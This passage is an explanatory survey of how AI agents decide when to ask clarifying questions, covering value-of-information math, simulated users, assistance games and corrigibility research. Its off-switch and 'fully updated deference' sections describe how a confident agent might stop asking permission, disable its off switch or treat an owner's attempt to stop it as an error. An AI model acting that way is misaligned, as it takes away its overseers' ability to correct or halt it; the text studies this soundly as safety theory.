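Δ is the loss that remains in the worse case when the agent chooses the safest plan. If one plan is best whether or not the fact is true, Δ is zero and asking about the fact can't improve the decision. A fact can therefore be bad news without being worth asking about. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so its Δ is zero once the agent knows everything else. The price of maltose does change the best recipe, so asking about it can improve the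 decision.

The value of a question also depends on what the agent already knows. In the ride task, a 25-minute limit on each ride doesn't affect the best plan when the agent has only the records, but it does once the agent has learned the other facts. The earlier return time for vehicle 1 matters a great deal at first but hardly at all once the agent knows the rest. An agent that writes its list of questions at the start and never revises it will misjudge how much some of them matter.

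The agents were poor at asking questions. Tang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When the agents had to find the missing facts themselves, their initial plans were unworkable on 58 to 98 percent of tasks, against 5 to 28 percent when they had all the facts from the start. GLM asked almost nothing. The other three uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that could change the best plan, only slightly more than the 32 to 41 percent they uncovered of the twins, the matching facts that could not.

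Even that small preference disappeared on the 17 large tasks where the program could calculate every fact's importance exactly. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions each and uncovered 37 percent of the relevant facts and 39 percent of the twins. This resembles Soares's picture of a system that asks about wind and elevation, except that the agents had a solver they could have used to test how much each possible answer would change the plan. Some researchers are already training models to ask better questions, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) bases its training on measurements of which missing information affects success in software tasks.

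The rules made the test harder than an ordinary conversation. The operator answered only questions about a particular object, so the agent learned nothing by asking "Any other constraints?" A real dispatcher might well answer that question by mentioning the driver who has to be back early. But people often don't mention what they take for granted, and the owner of the project files might not think of the contract until the agent mentioned it. Three of the four models were also "Flash" versions, a label companies usually give to faster and cheaper models, so the results may understate what the strongest models can do.

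The agent could revise a plan up to twice after the operator rejected it, which helped a great deal. GLM's average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62, although it had asked less than one question per task. The rejections led it to make corrections that it should have made earlier by asking.

### Simulated users

Researchers usually test agents' questions on another language model playing the user, because real people are slow and expensive. This *simulated user* may not behave like a real person. To check, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. When the agent's plan was wrong, people left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43 percent of their replies, often saying only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated user left out the fact in only 7 percent.

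An agent can do well with such a helpful user without asking good questions, because the user answers its mistakes with the missing facts. But the agent's initial plan was unworkable more often with the simulated user than with people (49 versus 33 percent of runs), while its final plan was unworkable slightly less often (6 versus 8 percent). Tang and colleagues used the human sessions to build a more realistic simulated user for their main results, which withheld the correcting fact in 48 percent of its replies. The participants were acting out a role with the facts in front of them, however, and a dispatcher with real passengers waiting might explain more or lose patience sooner.

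There is a similar gap in customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. The same agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. The simulated users were more polite and gave more information at the start, which leaves the agent with less to ask about. A person might begin by asking for help with a return, while a simulated user would supply a full name, an email address and an order number. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

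Researchers also cannot correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were also poorer stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for other groups.

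This affects some of the evidence about clarifying questions more than the rest. ClarEval's user is a script that recognises keywords and returns a prepared answer. Ambig-SWE's is GPT-4o, which is given the full issue and told which files need changing. Both are probably more dependable than a busy person, so the tests may overstate how much agents gain by asking. But the user's answers can't affect whether an agent asks a question in its first reply, so Ambig-SWE's figures for how often agents ask nothing are more reliable. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of the same tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order.

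## When a question is worth its cost

When the file agent notices that "clear out" could mean archive or delete, it still has to decide whether to interrupt the owner. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, recommends asking if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the burden of the question. That expected improvement is called the *value of information*. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) devoted a chapter of *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* to the idea. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, showed how to assign it a monetary value in a 1966 article, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

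The value of a question is the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the expected value of the best action now. Let *b* be the agent's belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible intents, and let V(*b*) be the expected value of the action that looks best under that belief. If the answer *y* would change the belief to *b*ᵧ, then

value of information = Σ *p*(*y*) V(*b*ᵧ) − V(*b*),

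where the sum runs over the possible answers and *p*(*y*) is the probability of each.

Say the agent gives a probability of 0.7 that the owner meant archiving and 0.3 that the owner meant deleting. Acting on the right reading is worth 10 and acting on the wrong one is worth −10. If the agent archives without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. A truthful answer would lead it to the right action every time, which is worth 10, or 6 more than archiving without asking. The agent should therefore ask if the owner's time and the delay are together worth less than 6.

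Calculating the average loss from mistakes gives the same figure. A wrong guess is 20 points worse than a right one, and the agent has a 30 percent chance of guessing wrong, so it loses 6 points on average by acting without the answer. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, call this the *expected regret* of acting now. It depends on both the stakes and the uncertainty. If the outcomes were worth 1 and −1, the agent would be just as unsure, but the answer would be worth only 0.6. An agent that follows a fixed rule such as "ask when less than 80 percent sure" will therefore ask too often about small matters or too rarely about large ones.

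### Why a free answer cannot hurt on average

An agent that gets an answer can always ignore it and do what it already planned to do. It changes its plan only if the answer makes another action look better. So if asking takes no time or effort, the agent can't expect to do worse by asking.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof, which the file example illustrates. Let *q* be the probability that the owner meant "archive". Archiving has an expected value of 20*q* − 10, and deleting has one of 10 − 20*q*. Plotted against *q*, these are straight lines that cross at *q* = 0.5. The agent takes the action with the higher expected value, so the value of its best action forms a V, with a height of 0 in the middle and 10 at each end.

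A V is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. An answer moves *q*, but the possible new values, weighted by the probability of each answer, must average to the old one. Here *q* moves to 1 with probability 0.7 or to 0 with probability 0.3, so the average is still 0.7. At 0.7, the line between the two ends of the V has a height of 10 and the V has a height of 4, and the gap between them is the value of the question. With more readings and more actions the graph has more dimensions, but the maximum of a set of linear functions is always convex, so the gap is never negative.

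The proof assumes that the question changes only what the agent knows, leaving it with the same actions and the same results from each. It also assumes that the agent predicts the answers correctly on average and updates its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. These assumptions can fail. The disk may fill up while the agent waits for a reply, or the question may change what the owner wants. The agent may also trust the answers too much. If they were right only 60 percent of the time and the agent always obeyed them, it would earn 2 on average, less than the 4 it would have earned by archiving without asking.

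Even when all the assumptions hold, a particular answer can do harm, so one bad result doesn't show that an agent was wrong to ask. Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract. Its cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 5/4, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. If the company were told its exact cost before bidding, it could expect to make 1/96 more. But in a second article, from 1967, Howard calculated that the information had a 19 in 32 chance of making no difference and a 7 in 32 chance of leaving the company worse off. For example, a company that learns its cost is low will bid lower to improve its chances, and may then find that it would have won with the higher bid.

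### Unreliable answers

People sometimes give the wrong answer because they are in a hurry, misread the question or forget what is in the folder. Suppose the owner's answer is right 80 percent of the time, whichever action they meant. Without an answer, the agent would archive, so asking helps only when the owner meant "delete" and says so, which happens 24 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.8). It does harm when the owner meant "archive" but says "delete", which happens 14 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.2). Each switch from archiving to deleting gains or loses 20 points, so the answer is worth 2 points on average (20 × (0.24 − 0.14)).

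An answer that is right only 70 percent of the time is worth nothing, because its gains and losses cancel out. One that is right 60 percent of the time is also worth nothing, because it can't change what the agent should do. If the owner said "delete", the probability that they meant "archive" would fall only from 70 to 61 percent, and the agent should still archive.

When an instruction has two readings with equal stakes, an answer is useful only if it is more reliable than the agent's own guess. An agent that is rightly 95 percent sure of what its user wants gains nothing from a distracted reply that has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. As agents get better at predicting people, answers will have to be more careful to be useful, and a person who has already answered twenty questions that day may not take that care.

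Howard used the clairvoyant to set an upper limit on the value of any real source of information. If a perfect answer about the files is worth 6, an imperfect one is worth at most 6. If asking would cost more than that, the agent can decide not to ask without estimating how reliable the owner is.

### Acting first and correcting later

So far the agent has had only one chance to act, but often it can act, see whether the user objects, and try again. Suppose the agent archives the files. If that was right, the result is worth 10. If not, the user complains, the agent deletes them, and the result is worth 9, because correcting a wrong guess subtracts 1. On average, acting first is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7. Asking first is worth 10 minus the burden of the question, so it is better only if that burden is less than 0.3. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that earlier research on clarifying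 questions usually left out the chance to correct a mistake, by ending the conversation as soon as the assistant acted.

The calculation changes if only one of the two actions is reversible. An agent can later delete files it has archived, but it may not be able to recover files it has deleted. The table shows the value of each choice, where *c* is the cost of a question.

| | "Archive" is 70% likely | "Delete" is 70% likely |
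|---|---|---|
| Archive, then delete if the owner objects | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| Delete at once | −4 | 4 |
| Ask first | 10 − *c* | 10 − *c* |

Even when the owner probably wants the files deleted, archiving them first is worth more than twice as much as deleting them immediately. This supports OpenAI's advice to archive old promotional emails when a user asks an AI to delete them.

But the owner has to notice the mistake. If the owner notices only half of the wrong guesses, archiving in the first column is worth 6.85 instead of 9.7, and a question is worth asking at any cost up to 3.15. An agent can therefore make acting first safer by saying clearly what it did and how to reverse it.

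### Information gain

Many systems choose their questions by a different measure, *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty from an answer. Its usual unit is the bit, the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. Asking whether to archive or delete yields about 0.88 of a bit rather than a full bit, because the agent already rates archiving as more likely.

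Suppose the agent also doesn't know whether the owner wants it to start with the largest or smallest folders, and considers both equally likely. Asking would yield one bit of information, but the answer is worth nothing if the files end up in the same place either way. An agent that picks the question with the highest information gain would still ask about folder order first, and if it could ask only one question, it would never find out whether to delete the files.

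Howard made the same complaint about attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of information to decisions. Under that theory, if losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, learning of either event gives you the same amount of information. Howard's bidding example shows how far the amount of information can differ from its value. The company's uncertainty about the lowest rival bid covers a range only twice as wide as its uncertainty about its own cost. But learning the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the cost, because only the rival bid lets the company decide whether to win the contract.

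Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, whose system REVOIR chooses questions by value of information, show that information gain is a special case of that measure. If an agent's only reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the user's true intent, and asking carries no penalty, then a question's value of information equals its information gain. An agent that chooses questions by information gain in effect treats certainty about the user's intent as the goal of the task.

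Information gain is still useful when nobody can say how bad mistakes would be, because an agent can calculate it from probabilities alone. It is also reasonable when the whole task is to identify the answer, as in Twenty Questions. Instructions are seldom like that, since most of the details an instruction leaves open don't matter to the person who gave it.

### Questions that only pay together

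Comparing one question at a time can also mislead an agent. Suppose the owner asks the file agent to combine the deadline lists from two projects. Each list has its dates either day first or month first, and the agent considers both equally likely and can't tell from the dates which format is used. The agent should join the lists as they are if their formats match, and convert one first if they don't. The right action is worth 10, and the wrong one, which scrambles the deadlines, is worth −10.

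If the agent asks nothing, its expected payoff is 0. Learning that the first list puts the day first doesn't change this, because the second list is still equally likely to match or not. The same is true of learning only about the second list. The two answers are worth 10 together but nothing separately. An agent that looks only one question ahead will therefore conclude that no question is worth even a small cost, and will join the lists without asking.

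In this case the agent could solve the problem by asking whether the two lists use the same format. But it has to think of that question, and some facts can't be combined into one question so easily. In Howard's example, learning the company's cost is worth 1/96 and learning the rival bid is worth 27/96, but learning both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum. A company that knows both can bid just below its rival whenever that would cover its cost, and stay out otherwise.

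Facts can also overlap. If the owner and the owner's assistant would both give the same truthful answer about the files, either answer alone is worth 6, and so are both together. An agent that added the separate values would ask both people when one answer is enough.

Looking further ahead avoids these errors, but the number of outcomes to consider grows quickly. With ten possible questions and two possible answers to each, an agent must consider 20 outcomes to look one question ahead, about 400 to look two ahead, and about 8,000 to look three ahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues look only one question ahead for this reason, and acknowledge that this makes their system short-sighted.

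### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An agent that has not been given an instruction must also consider whether the person wants help at all. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and could open the calendar to set up a meeting. It used the words in a message to estimate the probability *p* that the user wanted this. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or go ahead.

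Each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if they don't, so its expected value is a straight line in *p*:

expected value = *p* × (value if wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value if unwanted).

Doing nothing is best when *p* is low, and acting is best when *p* is high. Asking usually falls in between, because a needless question is less annoying than an unwanted action, and a user who wants the meeting set up would rather not be asked first. The lines therefore cross at two thresholds. Suppose doing the right thing without asking is worth 1, doing the wrong thing is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.8 either way. LookOut should then do nothing if *p* is below 20 percent, ask between 20 and 80 percent, and act above 80 percent. If the user is busier and asking is worth only 0.6, it should ask only when *p* is between 40 and 60 percent. If asking is worth less than 0.5, it should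 never ask.

The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in other work, which raises the threshold for acting, and less harm on a large screen where the calendar doesn't cover anything. A user in a rush loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. Users could set the values of these outcomes themselves or set the two thresholds directly. The program could also do less when its inference was uncertain. If it couldn't identify the day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user.

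The file agent can also do nothing, which limits how much a question can be worth. Suppose that leaving the files alone is worth 0 and a wrong, irreversible guess is worth −50. Acting on the likelier reading would then have an expected value of −8, so an agent that couldn't ask should leave the files alone. A truthful answer would raise the expected value from 0 to 10, so it is worth 10. It would be worth 18 to an agent that had to act, because that agent's expected value would rise from −8 to 10.

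People seem to weigh uncertainty and the downsides of each option in a similar way, though only roughly. Tsvilodub and colleagues had 125 people choose replies in scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. People more often chose to ask what the customer wanted when the menu was long and the customer's taste unknown, and tended to list everything when the menu was short. In a second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they would be to ask or act after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" The ratings for asking were about 20 points out of 100 higher with two cabinets than with one. A third cabinet didn't raise them further, although it increases the chance of a wrong guess from a half to two thirds. Higher stakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4 points. However, participants only imagined what they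 would do and didn't have to interrupt anybody.

### Where the numbers come from

The rule requires a probability for each reading, a scale for the losses and a value for the user's time. The examples above give all three, but a real agent has to estimate them and can get any of them wrong.

People find it hard to state their own probabilities. Raiffa and Schlaifer imagined someone who would bet at odds of 3 to 1 that the Democrats will win more than half the vote, and who then sees a poll in which only 45 of 100 voters support them. Bayes' rule gives new odds, but the person may refuse to bet at them, feeling that the formula gives the poll too much or too little weight. They must then either give up the new odds or revise the old ones.

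Language models have trouble with this too. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), models estimated probabilities for a set of possible answers, predicted how a user would reply to each question, and asked only if the expected gain exceeded the cost. Their probabilities were reasonably accurate when guessing an animal, but less so when diagnosing a disease from a patient's messages. The estimates were therefore worse where the stakes were higher, since a correct diagnosis counted for ten times as much as a correct animal.

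Dong and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model was confident enough. They tuned the simpler methods separately for each cost, and the table gives the best one's score. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and the scores combine the animal and disease tasks.

| Cost per question | Best simpler method | Value of information |
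|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

The method did better than the best simpler method when the penalty for asking was low and worse when it was high. At the highest penalty, the best simpler method was never to ask, which scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates should expect to score at least 0, because it can always choose not to ask. The method's negative score suggests that the model overestimated the value of the answers, although chance may also have played a part.

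Nobody has a good measure of how much a question burdens the user. Dong and colleagues applied the same penalty to every question, however many came before it, and called this a simplification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users set a limit on how many words they are willing to read or write in one message, and penalize only the words beyond it. Neither method accounts for what the user is doing at the time. LookOut did so in a small way by waiting longer before offering help with long emails, because Horvitz found that people wanted more time with them before accepting help.

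The losses are even harder to estimate, because they depend on facts the agent may not have. An agent that doesn't know about the signed contract in the old project folder can't consider the harm of losing it.

But rough estimates are often good enough. If the chance of a wrong guess is between 10 and 50 percent and a mistake costs 20, a truthful answer is worth between 2 and 10. An agent whose question costs 0.5 should ask wherever the probability falls in that range.

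Overconfidence does more damage. If the agent is 98 percent sure that the owner meant "archive", when 70 percent would be justified, it will value the answer at 0.4 instead of 6 and won't ask the question. If it has never considered the other reading, it will value the answer at zero.

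## Asking in assistance games

An assistance game treats the person as a second player who also acts and who wants the same result as the agent, whereas the value-of-information rule treats the person as a source of answers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard version. The title refers to inverse reinforcement learning, an older method in which a machine watches someone act and infers their goal.

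Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to fix two flaws in the older method. The first is that the robot adopts people's goals as its own. If it watches people in the morning and learns that they want coffee, its goal should be to get them coffee, not to have coffee itself. The second is that the method assumes people act as if nobody were learning from them. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher. The robot would learn more if the person explained the steps and showed it where the spare coffee is, and if it could ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

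In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that researchers had been able to match a system's behaviour to their own goals by ad hoc means because they worked mostly under laboratory conditions. Assistance games let them study how to match behaviour to goals properly.

### The game

An assistance game has these parts:

- a set of states the world can be in
- a set of actions for the person and another for the machine
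- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a reward that both players receive, which depends on the state, the two actions and a parameter θ
- a common prior, meaning starting probabilities for the state and θ that both players know
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

The parameter θ stands for the person's intent. At the start, θ is drawn at random from the prior, and only the person sees its value. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did.

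For the file agent, θ is either "archive" or "delete", with prior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The agent can archive, delete or ask, and the owner can reply. As before, the right action is worth 10 and the wrong one −10, and asking a question subtracts 0.5.

The standard game assumes the person knows θ from the start, so it doesn't cover an owner who hasn't decided what to do with the files. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a variant in which the person is still learning their own preferences.

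### Why asking needs no rule of its own

Asking a question moves no files and has an immediate reward of −0.5. It helps only because the owner's reply changes the agent's belief, which lets the agent choose the right action at the next step. Ignoring the discount, asking first is worth 9.5 and archiving immediately is worth 4. An agent that maximises its reward over the whole game will therefore ask, although it has no rule about asking.

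So far this is only the value of information, but the game also gives the person a reason to be informative. Both players receive the same reward, so both gain when the person teaches and the machine learns, and neither needs teaching or learning as a separate goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot making office supplies. The person first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.51, someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that began by considering every θ equally likely, and assumes the person chose the most valuable pair, will then estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot learns that the two kinds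 are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

The person can teach this way only if they know how the robot will interpret what they do. The game assumes this knowledge, but a new user of an AI agent doesn't have it.

### Reducing the game to one player

Games between players with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of strategies can be found by solving a problem with a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who chooses strategies for both players before the person sees θ. The machine can therefore base its choices on the current state and its belief about θ, without remembering the whole conversation.

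Real people don't follow a coordinator's plan, so researchers often fix a model of the person instead. Let π(*a* | *s*, θ) be the probability that someone with intent θ does *a* in state *s*. The person then becomes part of the machine's environment, and the machine faces an ordinary problem of acting with incomplete information. When the person does *a*, the machine updates its belief *b* by Bayes' rule:

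new *b*(θ) ∝ π(*a* | *s*, θ) × old *b*(θ),

where ∝ means that the machine rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A reply to a question is one more action *a*, and so is a gesture, a correction or silence.

In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) modelled the person as someone who plans for both players and then mentions part of the plan. They did this because solving the full assistance game is intractable and may assume too much rationality in people. An assistant with a good model of the person can often act without asking a clarifying question. In one of their puzzles, the person says "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are several red keys, and the assistant picks the one that fits what the person seems to be doing. In a household scene, the person puts three plates on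 the table and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to infer how many.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that if the assistant treats its own behaviour as part of the person's plan, it may take its own inaction so far as evidence that the person needs no help. It should update its beliefs only on what the person does.

### Asking later, and only about what matters

Shah, Freire and colleagues compared two designs, reward learning and assistance, in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which Rohin Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL. In reward learning, one module works out what the person wants and another then acts on the result. In assistance, a single system does both, so its plans can include asking questions later.

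Suppose a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. But the crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make that first, ask about the filling when Alice comes home, and then finish the pie. A reward learner can't make this plan, because it has to finish learning before it starts to act.

The file agent could do the same while the owner is in a meeting. It needs a list of the old files whether it is going to archive them or delete them, so it can make the list first. It may then find the signed contract and ask a better question than it could have asked at the start. However, the early steps have to suit every reading of the instruction, and the robot's work on the crust is wasted if Alice can't eat wheat.

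Assistance also avoids pointless questions. Shah imagined a household robot that asks when its owner likes to eat dinner, what colour they would paint their house, and where they would want to hide if Martians landed. These questions are all about θ, so a reward learner has no reason to skip any of them. An assistant considers what it is likely to have to do, so it would ask about Martians only if they were on their way. In principle, this also solves Soares's problem of the system that asks about wind patterns before it asks about brains. In practice, the agents that Tang and colleagues tested fell far short of this.

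An assistant can also learn while it helps. If it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl without asking. Assistance loses its advantages over reward learning if all communication has to come before any action, because the two designs are then equivalent. Shah also said that the paper describes how an ideal agent would behave, not how to build one.

### An assistant that learned to ask by moving

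In these examples, the designers gave the agent an "ask" action. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) describe an assistant that learned to ask without one. They trained two neural networks together in small grid worlds, an assistant and a "principal" that stood in for a person. The two could not talk to each other, and only the principal always knew which kind of object to collect. Both gained a point for each correct object and lost one for each wrong object.

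One experiment took place in a tiny L-shaped world with a single object, where each network could see only one square in each direction. The principal lost 0.1 points for every move. In half of the games, the assistant also knew which kind of object to collect, so the principal had little reason to volunteer it.

When the assistant didn't know whether to collect an object, it moved into the principal's view. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards the object only if the assistant should collect it. The pair averaged 0.4 points per game, with 0.5 from the assistant and −0.1 from the principal. The assistant's move worked as a question because the principal had learned to respond to it.

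Woodward and colleagues did not test this exchange with people, but they did test assistants from another experiment, where the assistant had to work out whether to collect lemons or plums by watching its partner. Ten people averaged 4.2 points with an assistant and 3.8 alone. The assistants scored 4.6 with the networks they had trained with. The assistants inferred the wrong fruit in 12 percent of games with people, and when those games were excluded, the people did as well as the networks.

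The two networks had apparently developed habits that people didn't share. In another experiment, each pair always made its first move in the same direction, but the direction differed from pair to pair. A question that emerges this way may make sense only to the partner it evolved with.

### The off-switch game

The simplest question an agent can ask is whether it may go ahead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering an action and a person who can switch it off. The robot can act immediately (disabling the switch if necessary), switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

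Suppose the file agent is considering a deletion that is worth 10 if the owner wants it and −10 if not. Switching the agent off leaves the files alone, which is worth 0. If the probability that the owner wants the deletion is *p*, acting immediately is worth 20*p* − 10. If the agent waits, an owner who always decides correctly will allow a deletion they want and stop one they don't, so waiting is worth 10*p*. Waiting is therefore better by 10(1 − *p*), which is never negative. *The Off-Switch Game* compares this result to the theorem that the expected value of information is never negative. Pressing the switch amounts to answering "no", and it prevents only a deletion that would have done harm.

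But owners sometimes make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*).

| Chance that the owner wants the deletion | Act immediately | Wait for an owner who is always right | Wait for an owner who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Waiting for the owner's decision, like asking a question, helps only if the owner is more reliable than the agent's own guess, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues require that the owner not be too irrational. The owner also has to know what the action will do. An owner who has forgotten about a signed contract may let the agent delete it.

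### Fully updated deference

As the table shows, the agent has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident. Critics on Arbital called this the problem of *fully updated deference*. In an assistance game, the agent defers to the person because the person's choices carry information about θ. Once the agent believes it has learned all it can from those choices, it has no reason to ask for permission or to leave the off switch working.

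The agent may stop asking before it is certain. Suppose it is 80 percent sure that the owner wants the files deleted, and it expects any further answer to be no better than a coin toss because the owner is tired of the subject. Asking can't help, so it deletes the files. It might also stop asking because it has found a better source of information than the owner's answers, such as the owner's email.

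Stuart Russell, a co-author of both 2016 papers, and other defenders of assistance games reply that an agent with nothing left to learn is dangerous only if it is wrong. If it has learned what a person wants, switching it off would only leave that person worse off. These defenders also expect that there will nearly always be something left to learn, since people's preferences are complicated and change over time. They see the danger as an agent becoming certain too early, so they think its designers should give it a broad prior that doesn't rule anything out.

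This reply is correct if the agent's model of its owner is correct. But people want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made a mistake, and that mistake may be in the model. An agent that is confident in a bad model will interpret its owner's attempt to stop it as an error by the owner.

### When the prior leaves out the truth

Because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each intent, an intent that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the person says.

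Suppose the agent has considered only "archive everything" and "delete everything", but the owner wants the old files deleted except for any with a signature. The agent asks, and the owner gives exactly that instruction. This reply is unlikely under both of the agent's readings, say 1 percent if the owner wants everything deleted and 0.1 percent if the owner wants everything archived. The probability of "delete everything" then rises from 30 to 81 percent. If the owner repeats the instruction and the agent treats this as fresh evidence, the probability rises to 98 percent, and the agent is almost sure that it should delete the signed files the owner has twice told it to keep.

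The agent could watch for surprises and stop to ask an open question when one occurs. Its model gave the owner's first reply a total probability of less than half a percent, which suggests that something is missing from the model. But watching for surprises is a separate rule about when to ask, and the game was supposed to make such a rule unnecessary.

A broad prior would also solve the problem, but it is hard to compute with. If the owner might want to keep, archive or delete each of 340 files, there are about 10^162 possible intents. *AvE* (2020) proposes doing without a list of candidate goals when there are many of them or they are hard to identify. The assistant instead tries to increase the person's control over their environment, so that they can reach whatever goal they have. A file agent built this way would tend to archive, because archiving leaves more choices open, even when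 the owner wants the files gone.

### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could solve only assistance games with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) approximately solved one with more than 10^400 possible goals, using a fixed model of the person. The game is set in a world based on Minecraft, where a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The assistant can move around and place or break blocks, but it can't speak. Each correct block placed or broken earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

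With a standard training method, the assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early attempts lost points. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network estimates which of ten block types belongs at each position and predicts what the person will do next. Because it estimates each position separately, the system doesn't have to list the possible houses. A search program then uses the network's predictions to compare possible moves. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26 percent of the house and reduced the person's block placements and removals from 245 to 179.

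The simulated person was based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models. Those that assumed people play almost optimally predicted the real players badly and built much faster than the real players did. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation of the recordings with some planning.

In the human study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 out of five for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that the assistant would break the remaining misplaced blocks after they broke one or two.

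This is a good result for learning from corrections, but it provides little evidence about asking. The assistant acts first and lets the person correct it, which works because a misplaced block is easy to remove. The approach also depends on new users behaving roughly like the five people in the recordings and wanting houses like those in the training data, so someone building a ship would probably get less help.

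Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating chat messages as actions in the same kind of game. One language model would play a user with a task in mind, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, at least when the task is too complicated to describe in a message or two. But it would learn by questioning simulated users, who tend to be more forthcoming than real ones.

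### New theory in 2026

A prior can cause trouble even when it includes the true goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. The person wants one of two shapes, and they have already stacked two blocks. The next block has to go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B.

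A naive robot assumes that the person builds as if alone. On that assumption, someone who wants A will always put the next block at the side, and someone who wants B will do so half the time. Seeing a block at the side therefore raises the robot's probability for A from *b* to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). If *b* is 0.3, the probability rises only to 0.46, and the robot still builds B. If the person puts the block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want B. Whenever *b* is below one third, someone who wants A therefore cannot stop the robot from building B.

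Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes people choose their moves partly to inform it. The robot infers that a block at the side means A, because someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to remove all doubt. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to find the best strategies in games where each goal can have its own signal like this. The person can then correct the robot however strongly it leaned towards the other shape.

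This assumes that the person knows what they want, knows what the robot initially believes, and thinks about how it will interpret each move. Someone who wants B and puts the block at the side without thinking will get A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot still gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. They argue that this is because it responds more to what people do. A robot that could talk might just ask which shape the person wanted.

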